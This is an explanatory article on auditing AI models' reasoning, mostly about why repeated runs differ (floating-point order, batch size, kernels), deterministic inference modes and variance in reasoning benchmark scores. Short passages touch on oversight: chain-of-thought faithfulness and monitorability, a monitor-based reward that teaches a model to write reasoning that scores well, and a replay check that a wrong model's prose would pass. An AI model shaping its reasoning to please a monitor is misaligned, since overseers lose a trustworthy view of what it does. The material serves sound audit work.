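# Reproducing and auditing the reasoning of AI models: repeat tests, logs and anomaly detection during development

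## What an audit of a model's reasoning has to establish

An audit of an AI model's reasoning examines how the model arrived at its answers, and how its developers trained and tested it, so that people outside the company can rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in general as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An accountant who doubts a total can add the column up again, but even that kind of check is hard for a language model. The model can produce different text when asked the same question a minute later, its explanation of an answer may not describe what produced that answer, and few outsiders have seen the weeks or months of training behind it.

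### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words, sometimes single characters. From all the tokens so far it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, z, into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software that runs the model samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

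*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a single step of text generation. After "The dog chased", with a toy vocabulary of three words, the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, so about one run in three continues with something other than "cat". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86 (the paper prints 0.90, which doesn't match its own scores). At temperature 2 it falls to 0.50. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. In principle this returns the same text on every run, but in practice it often doesn't, because of floating-point rounding.

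Small chances of sampling a different token add up over a long text. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 500 steps, the chance that a sampled run takes it every time is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%.

Developers train many current models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought, also called written reasoning, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and judges coffee beans the best fit. The first model's defence cannot have produced its answer, because the defence came afterwards and each token depends only on the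 tokens before it. The reasoning model's text comes before its answer and could have produced it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

Models can also act, through what engineers call tool calls. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a command. The surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model resumes generating. A trajectory is the full sequence of one session, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Anyone who wants to repeat a trajectory has to account for the tools as well as the model, because a tool may return a different result the second time, for example if a web page has changed.

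### The development pipeline and its records

In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. They can keep the data and its order, the code, a log of the error at every step, and checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of the weights, but few developers publish all of this. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and their account shows how an ordinary run proceeds. Pretraining the larger model took about 47 days, including restarts after crashes. The later stages took about nine more days, and the team ran each of them several times with different settings. The published model therefore resulted from choosing among runs, and an auditor who received only the chosen run's log would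 miss part of how the model was produced.

Records also get lost through oversight. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the training of a small Tamil-language model. The team copied checkpoints off the training machine about every two hours, but discovered during the run that the per-step metrics, validation records and logs existed only on that machine. If the machine had failed before they fixed this, they would have kept the weights but lost much of the record of how they were trained.

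In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that checks a sum or runs a piece of code, or it can be another model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) combines the two by basing its reward on a verifier that checks the outcome and a second model, with fixed weights, that monitors the reasoning. The records from this stage can include the tasks, the trajectories, every score and the exact version of the grader. An auditor of reasoning should want the grader in particular, because a reward that depends on the written reasoning teaches the model, among other things, to write reasoning that scores well.

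Evaluation follows training, though the two overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues list test questions, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of what the model wrote among the evidence a developer can show from evaluation. Internal use, in which the company's own staff and systems work with the model, can leave system logs, monitoring dashboards, approval emails and escalation threads. Release adds the production system's configuration and user complaints. A laboratory may not let an outsider read all of these records. Even a well-supported finding can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model or the software around it, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds.

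### Four questions

An auditor with an answer, a chain of thought and some portion of these records can ask:

1. Can I obtain the same output again?
2. Did it come from the model and settings that the developer names?
3. Does the written reasoning show what produced it?
4. Did anything abnormal happen on the way?

Whether an auditor can obtain the same output again depends on which part of the work they repeat. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, sent 320 requests to dated snapshots of two OpenAI models at temperature 1.0. The steps after the replies repeat exactly. The researchers executed the stored programs forwards and in reverse in fresh processes, and all 640 pairs of results agreed byte for byte. Repeating the requests, however, does not produce bit-for-bit identical replies. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from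 Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction. It reserves "exact reproduction" for archived outputs and treats any new output as a statistical replication, because a model may change after publication. Keeping the original replies is easier than trying to reproduce the results without them. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) report on 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced its original results.

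The settings behind an output include much more than the model's name and temperature, so a developer could name the model truthfully and still leave out whatever determined its score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model the same school mathematics problems twice and changed only the maximum length of the answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma also cites a survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on such problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines, the programs that run a model, with everything else the same.

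One way to check the stated model is replay, which means running it again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) bases a proposal for AI agents on this method. It requires a match score of 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, which models tend to paraphrase when rerun. But outputs from different providers' models matched each other at 0.114 on average, so on those figures a typical answer from the wrong model would pass the prose check.

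Even with a perfect replay and a confirmed model, an audit still has to establish how faithful the written reasoning is, meaning how closely it reflects what actually led to the answer. A related property, monitorability, is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, its actions or its internal activity. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to the written text and then to whoever monitors it, with action as a further link for agents. Each link can fail independently. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) compared model families during reinforcement learning and found that gains in reasoning performance did not imply gains in transparency, which depended heavily on the training data.

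### Three levels of reproducibility

"Reproducible" needs a qualifier. Take the problem 17 × 24 and run it five times, in three imaginary cases.

| Run | Identical text | Different text, same answer | A different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 340 + 68 = 408 |
| 2 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 240 + 168 = 408 | 240 + 168 = 408 |
| 3 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 425 − 17 = 408 | 340 + 58 = 398 |
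| 4 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 480 − 72 = 408 | 425 − 17 = 408 |
| 5 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 480 − 72 = 408 |

Bitwise reproducibility means a repeated computation returns exactly the same numbers and therefore the same text, as in the column of identical runs. Conclusion stability means repeated runs reach the same answer or action, whatever the wording. In the middle case, the conclusion is stable even though the model splits the sum differently from run to run.

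The last column has neither, though it may still have distributional reproducibility, which means that outputs differ from run to run but follow the same probabilities. Say the model gets this problem right 80% of the time. Two auditors who each run it 1,000 times will both count close to 800 correct answers, even though many of their individual runs will differ. Five runs are too few to show this. With an 80% success rate, all five come out right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about one auditor in three would see only correct answers and miss the 20% failure rate.

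In real systems too, the text and individual answers can change while the average score stays almost the same. When Verma turned on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation when prompts share an opening, the text changed on 34–47% of prompts across three models. Average accuracy barely changed, but between 1.1% and 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or larger share went from wrong to right. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports a comparable result over ten repetitions of standard tests. Total scores were very similar, but some models changed their answers to individual questions much more than others.

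The level of reproducibility an audit needs depends on its purpose. Verma assigns exact replay to forensic work and bug-hunting, stable outcomes to changes in a live product, and stable averages to research claims. This scheme is his own and others would divide the levels differently, but an auditor has to choose one before running anything. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that bitwise reproducibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for many safety questions, which depend on the probability of a rare, extreme output. That seems right for estimating risk, because a greedy run that always returns 408 does not show that one sampled run in five returns 398. The argument is less persuasive after an incident, when investigators need the particular text the model wrote and a stored trajectory serves them better than any rerun.

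### Exact repetition of an error

None of the three levels implies that an answer is correct. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked each ten times for the top 20 from a borderline group. She measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Each model chose the same genes every time, scoring 1.00. Overlap with the reference list was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude. The study is small and uses a single dataset, so its ranking of the models means little. The gap between stability and correctness has more support, because it also appears in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), where six models followed coloured paths through images. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in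 41.7–74.3% of cases, too often to be explained by chance given the number of possible sequences.

Rewording a question does not always expose a wrong answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2, a small open model, picked the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical questions.

Across 8,000 agent runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers. On the hardest questions the relation reversed, and the scoring program marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form, which leaves roughly 36 errors. Consistency was therefore misleading on the hardest questions, where an auditor would most like to rely on it.

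### Abnormal compared with what?

An anomaly is a departure from what developers intended or expected, so an auditor has to know the normal range to recognise one. Suppose an auditor reruns a set of prompts and 40% of the texts differ. In Verma's tests, reruns of one model on the same attention backend, the code for one of the model's core operations, produced different texts for under 1% of prompts. Switching to another backend changed the texts for 39–55% of prompts, depending on the model. The auditor's 40% is therefore alarming only if nobody updated the software between runs.

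A range is most useful when someone has written it down. When the Agaram team converted a checkpoint to another file format, they compared the logits of the two versions and found a largest difference of 0.0051, against a threshold of 0.018, so anyone can see that the conversion passed. A discrepancy in *Mostly Reading* (2026) is harder to interpret. The paper's main runs agreed string for string on all 1,393 generations compared, but two archived runs from the same code and the same items agreed on only 883 of 1,050. The surviving records do not show whether the cause was a harmless difference between machines or a real fault, and it is now too late to find out.

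### Kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on the four questions, and each has a limit that more of the same evidence will not remove.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | Why identical requests give different text, and how to prevent it | Whether the repeated answer is right |
| Repeated runs | How often texts, answers and scores change | What causes the changes |
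| Statistical tests on outputs | Whether outputs fit the stated model and settings | Differences too small for the sample to reveal |
| Interventions on prompts and reasoning | Whether a change to the text changes the answer | Cases that nobody tried |
| Trials with planted faults | How often auditors find a fault that someone hid on purpose | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Engineering records | What happened in a run, step by step | Whatever nobody logged |
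| Monitoring reports | What developers noticed in training and internal use | What their monitors missed |
| Published audit arrangements | What outsiders may inspect, and on what terms | What they would find with wider access |

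## Why the same model gives different answers to the same prompt

Even greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them and the software that runs a language model doesn't always add them in the same order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Because sums are rounded to fit this form, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1230. It rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

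(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240

Exact addition is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. Floating-point addition is not.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The two totals differ in the last bit in BF16 but agree in the 32-bit format FP32. Such differences are rarer in FP32 but still occur, for example when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where the order matters in both formats. Longer sums have more possible totals. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, takes eight numbers that should cancel to zero, shuffles them 10,000 times and gets 102 different totals.

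### Why the order changes

Language models mostly run on GPUs, chips with a hundred or more cores that compute in parallel. The common explanation for varying output is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the rounding differs from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation in which thread scheduling determines the order.

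The forward pass, the computation that turns tokens into logits, hardly ever uses atomic adds, so they don't fully explain why answers differ. There are usually enough separate sums to give each core its own. When several cores share one sum, a further step can combine their partial totals in a fixed order. An identical batch of requests therefore gives identical results. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

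The batch does change. A server processes many users' requests together to use the GPU more efficiently, and the batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. GPU programs called kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers. We can apply this example to the row 1230, 0, 4 and 4 on the three-digit machine. When the row is alone in the batch, two cores split it so that neither is idle, and compute (1230 + 0) + (4 + 4) = 1240. In a batch of four rows, there is enough work for every core, so one core adds the whole row from left to right and gets 1230. Each total is repeatable as long as the batch size stays the same.

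Thinking Machines Lab shows the same effect on a real GPU by multiplying one row of a matrix alone and then as part of all 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669.25, in sums whose individual terms are as large as a million. The server is deterministic from the operator's side, since the same set of requests gives the same outputs, but a user sees only their own request and can't see how busy the server was. CPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) have the same problem.

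*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept one request fixed and varied the other requests processed alongside it. Changing the number of other requests often changed the result, but changing their text never did. The variation therefore doesn't mean that one user's text leaks into another's answer.

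Identical batches usually repeat exactly, but there are exceptions. Cankaya ran Qwen 3 8B, an open model, with its weights compressed to integers by a method called GPTQ. Repeated runs diverged with one kernel, whose source code contained atomic adds, but agreed with another kernel for the same weights. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's GH200 chip, a rerun within the same process matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions, even with the deterministic setting in PyTorch, the software framework. The cause was an attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and disabling it made every position match. An auditor should therefore run one identical batch twice before attributing any variation to server load.

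### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

A change in the last bits of a logit usually has no effect on greedy decoding, because the most probable token stays ahead. But it can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a second run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. Such near-ties are common in reasoning models, and there are more of them because the outputs are long.

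Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It generated 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the completions diverged further after that. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

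Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and this affects later tokens more than rounding does. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama 3.1 8B and then repeated them on a server with changing batches. Most outputs agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. The comparison was made position by position, so a single extra word misaligns everything after it even if the meaning is the same. The result therefore shows how fast the wording diverges but gives little evidence about whether the conclusions do.

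### Three operations to fix

Batch invariance means that the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) defines a kernel K as batch-invariant if, for any request x at position i in batch B and position j in batch B′, K(B)ᵢ and K(B′)ⱼ are bitwise identical on the same hardware and software. Operations that treat each number separately normally satisfy this already, but Thinking Machines Lab had to fix the three operations that add numbers up.

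**RMSNorm** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, dividing each by the root of their mean square:

yᵢ = wᵢ xᵢ / √(mean(x²))

The mean requires a sum over the whole list. With a large batch, each core adds up one token's list alone and can then take another without changing the order of any sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so an ordinary kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order. Never splitting a list avoids this. Some cores then stay idle, but this is acceptable because a small batch runs quickly anyway.

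**Matrix multiplication** takes up most of the computation. A kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy the 132 cores of NVIDIA's H100. Ordinary kernels then split each sum among several cores, which is called split-K. For small batches they may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. Batch-invariant kernels use one configuration for every size. Thinking Machines Lab found them about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on one of Llama's matrix shapes and found a peak speed 63% lower, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to every model and GPU.

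**Attention** is the hardest operation to make consistent because it sums over all the earlier tokens in the text, and the order of the sums can depend on how the engine divides those tokens. The engine stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, in a cache. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens might have 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, but if all 128 tokens are new, it needs four in total. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins fixes this by making the layout the same in both cases.

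Generating one token at a time creates a further difficulty because each request offers little parallel work. With a long cache, the kernel has to split the sum or run very slowly. The usual method divides the cache evenly into as many pieces as it takes to occupy the GPU, so a cache of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same cache always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the partial sums are the same at any load.

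The engine must also cut at these boundaries when it processes a long prompt in chunks. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of the open-source inference engine SGLang, gives an example with chunks of 8,192 tokens and two prompts of 6,000 each. The first chunk would hold all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so where the second prompt was cut would depend on the length of the first. SGLang now cuts only at multiples of the piece size, which is 2,048 in this example, and leaves the remaining 144 tokens for the next chunk.

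*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another design, used by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, with two attention kernels. One gives each sequence to a single core, and the other spreads a sequence over several cores. The second adds in exactly the same order as the first, so the engine can switch between them as load changes without changing the result. By DeepSeek's own assessment, the overhead is negligible.

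### What deterministic modes cost

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short completions from Qwen3-8B on one GPU, using the open-source engine vLLM. The default version took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. An improved attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default. In the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

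Later measurements by outside researchers are less favourable. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on SGLang, with deterministic mode turned on because one request needed it. All eleven slowed down because they shared a batch. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74% on large models.

| Measured by | Software and workload | Default | Deterministic mode |
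|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, 1,000 short completions | 26 s | 55 s, later 42 s |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 256 requests, three lengths | baseline | 34% longer on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, one generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

The workloads differ too much for the table to show a trend. It does suggest why providers don't run everything this way.

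Two methods avoid some of the slowdown of batch-invariant kernels by keeping the ordinary, faster ones. Most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch alike as long as the batch size is fixed, so Zhao and colleagues pad each generation step to a constant size, 256 in their tests, and process each prompt separately. Throughput was 15–324% higher than in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Padding wastes computation when few requests are active, and with only one, their method was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded size exceeded 64. They tested determinism on only 32 prompts per model, with up to eight tokens each, but they also give a proof that covers longer outputs.

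In the method of Gond and colleagues, the server generates tokens as usual, then recomputes them in fixed-size windows. If a token differs, the server discards the text from that point and resumes from the last match. More than half of requests needed no rollback. The server does the extra computation only when a user requests deterministic output, which would suit an auditor whose queries make up a tiny part of a provider's traffic.

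Anyone with the weights can also reduce the problem by computing in FP32. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in BF16 to save memory and convert them to FP32 for each calculation. Near-ties then flip much less often, though some may still flip.

### What the modes support, and how well they work

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the engine's documentation page, still labels the mode as beta. It supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, three families of AMD's Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs that can run the Triton kernel language. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three attention backends, one of which cannot reuse cached prompt openings in this mode.

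Both engines can also repeat sampled text at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. SGLang generates noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed and logits then always give the same token, regardless of the other requests in the batch.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes more strictly. They compared complete sets of logits, bit by bit, while varying the batch, the chunk size, the use of cached text, and whether the engine read a passage as a prompt or generated it token by token. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode produced matching logits in all 784 comparisons with either of two attention backends. SGLang's mode did the same with one backend, but with the other it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading a passage and generating it. On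 Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations of engine and backend produced some mismatches in every category of comparison.

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the intended use. Still, an auditor who sees "deterministic" in a configuration file should ask which model and backend were tested. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and it passed every comparison on seven models. Vosti runs on a single GPU, and the proof does not cover the compiler or the chip.

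New kernels can reintroduce batch dependence. Bao and colleagues examined GPU kernels written by AI agents and released by other groups, and found that 19 of the 83 to which batch invariance applied violated it. Batch-dependent kernels can pass the usual tests, which check speed and agreement with a reference within some tolerance.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The same rounding differences affect reinforcement learning, where two programs usually run the model. The sampler, an inference engine, generates the model's attempts at each task. The trainer recomputes the probability of each token in those attempts and adjusts the weights. Engineers optimise the two programs for different purposes, so the probabilities differ slightly even when the weights are identical.

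Standard training methods assume that training is on-policy, meaning that the attempts come from the policy the trainer is updating. A policy is the model's set of probabilities for its next token. If the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's, the attempts come from a slightly different policy, and the training is off-policy with no error message to show it.

Developers can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities:

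w = p(trainer) / p(sampler)

If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.48, the weight is 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. Small gaps can compound over a long text. A weight of 0.999 at each of 4,096 tokens multiplies to about 0.017 for the whole sequence, though real errors go in both directions and partly cancel.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways, with attempts of up to 4,096 tokens. It tracked the KL divergence between sampler and trainer, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities:

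KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

The KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer is zero only when the two are identical. In the run without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and the divergence spiked at about the same time, around step 318. With the ratio correction, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed near 0.001, with occasional spikes. In the third run, the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit, so the divergence was exactly zero throughout, and training was again smooth.

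These three runs used one setup, so they don't show how often an uncorrected run collapses. The corrected run also succeeded, so stable training does not require bitwise agreement. Agreement is still useful for auditing, because a developer who expects a divergence of exactly zero can treat any other value as an anomaly. Otherwise, a nonzero divergence could come from harmless rounding or from a real fault, such as a sampler with outdated weights.

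Batch-invariant kernels alone don't eliminate the numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. The sampler often splits each matrix across several GPUs (tensor parallelism), while the trainer computes it on one. Adding up the parts from several GPUs changes the order of summation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order within and across GPUs, so the result is identical to the bit regardless of the number of GPUs.

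Training also includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and still uses atomic adds. DeepSeek replaced them by giving each core its own buffer and then summing the buffers in a fixed order. After LMSYS switched to an older attention kernel and set several options for deterministic training, two independent training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. With this control, a developer can repeat part of a run exactly, which also helps to find faulty chips.

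### Other hardware, other versions and closed models

All these guarantees assume the same hardware and software. Cankaya tested which changes alter the bits when the engine runs in its ordinary mode:

| Change | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU model | None |
| Dividing the layers among more GPUs | None |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 (NVIDIA's GPU software), on an A100 | None |
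| CUDA 11.8 to 12.0 | Different |
| Another GPU model | Different |
| Another number format or attention kernel | Different, usually by more than for another GPU model |
| Another batch size | Often different; none when reading prompts above about 4,000 tokens |

Major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. A developer who updates the software after an incident may therefore be unable to reproduce what the model wrote, even with the same weights, the same prompt and a batch-invariant engine.

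Cankaya argues that exact checking needs no special kernels if the operator keeps the right records. Most of the conditions stay fixed while a server runs, and recording the batch size adds one whole number to the log for each forward pass. The results of Qin and colleagues suggest that these records are not enough for some servers. In its default mode, vLLM also gave different logits when they changed the chunk size or reused cached text. With Gemma 3, one attention kernel chose its method based partly on a length limit for the whole batch, so the length of another text in the batch could affect the output. A log for exact replay would have to include these details too.

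The auditor may not need the original type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and H100. Most tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered a complete forward pass. These tests are much smaller than a replay of a frontier model's trajectory, but they show that the differences between GPUs are predictable.

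An outside user of a closed model can set the temperature to 0 and, with some providers, supply a seed. The provider chooses the GPUs, engine version, number format and caching, and the batch size depends on other customers' requests at that moment. If a repeated request returns a different text, the user cannot tell whether the cause was server load, a software update or a different model. To identify the cause, an auditor needs the provider to run the requests in a deterministic mode or hand over the configuration and batch records from the original run.

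## How much reasoning and scores vary over repeated runs

Rounding differences matter to an auditor because they can change a model's score as well as the wording of its answers. Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model the same 30 mathematics problems several times under greedy decoding, changing only the number of GPUs and the batch size. On A100 GPUs in BF16, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems, depending on the configuration.

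### Measures of variation

Suppose a model answers N questions in each of k runs, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if run j gets question i right and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy of one run and the mean accuracy over k runs are:

Aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ

Ā = (1/k) Σⱼ Aⱼ

Researchers often call the mean pass@1, because it estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from the mean:

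s = √( Σⱼ (Aⱼ − Ā)² / (k − 1) )

The k runs can be repetitions of one configuration or single runs in k different configurations.

Two other measures look at individual questions. The position of the first differing token is the earliest point at which the texts y of the different runs don't all agree:

D = min { t : yₜ⁽ᵃ⁾ ≠ yₜ⁽ᵇ⁾ for some runs a and b }

The flip share is the share of questions that some runs get right and others get wrong:

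F = (number of questions with 0 < Σⱼ zᵢⱼ < k) / N

The flip share rises with the number of runs. A question that a model solves 90% of the time gives mixed results in 27% of sets of three runs but in 65% of sets of ten. Flip shares are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

### Greedy decoding in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested two small DeepSeek reasoning models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and two models that answer without long written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The five benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 more) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They ran each model on each benchmark in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit number format more precise than BF16. For each format, they used 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or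 four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

These are the standard deviations over the 12 configurations in BF16, with accuracy in percentage points and length in tokens:

| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench parts | Length, AIME'24 | Length, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reasoning model (Qwen) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 1.19–2.28 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model (Llama) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.08–2.31 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
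| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.40–1.44 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.65–1.00 | 119 | 124 |

In FP32, accuracy on AIME'24 did not vary, and the largest standard deviation on any other benchmark was 0.78 points. Results in FP16 mostly varied more than in FP32 and less than in BF16, but the Llama reasoning model varied more on AIME'24 in FP16 (6.00 points) than in BF16. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can produce a reversal like this.

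In BF16, accuracy varied more for both reasoning models than for the two ordinary models on all five benchmarks. The gap is widest on AIME'24, partly because the problems are hard. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers instead, the two ordinary models solved only about 11% and 4% of these problems, so their accuracy had little room to fall. On MATH500, where all four models solve many problems, the gap is much smaller.

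The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, 16 times the 2,048-token limit for the others, which left more room for their output lengths to differ. But their lengths varied more than 30 times as much on both mathematics tests.

### From one token to a different chain of thought

Changing the configuration shifts every probability slightly. For the Qwen reasoning model, the standard deviation of the leading token's probability was about 0.4–0.6 percentage points in BF16 and less than 0.1 in FP16. Such shifts change the text only where the top tokens are nearly tied, but this happens many times in a long output. If rounding reversed one choice in 1,000, a 200-token answer would stay the same 82% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of thought almost never would.

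On AIME'24 in BF16, the Qwen reasoning model's outputs first differed at token 46 on average, so nearly all of the reasoning came after that point. One run might begin by factoring an equation and another by substituting values. Each run then continues from what it has already written, so one may make a mistake in a step the other never takes, or run out of tokens while checking its work.

With more precise number formats, the same model's texts diverge later or not at all. On MATH500, they differed on 99.6% of problems in BF16, with the first difference at token 65 on average. In FP16, they differed on 86%, with the first difference at token 395. In FP32, they differed on 5.8% according to the paper's table (its text gives 2.2%), with the first difference at around token 1,826.

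Runs can differ in their text and still reach the same answer. In BF16, Qwen2.5's texts diverged on all 30 AIME'24 problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.71 percentage points, or about half a problem.

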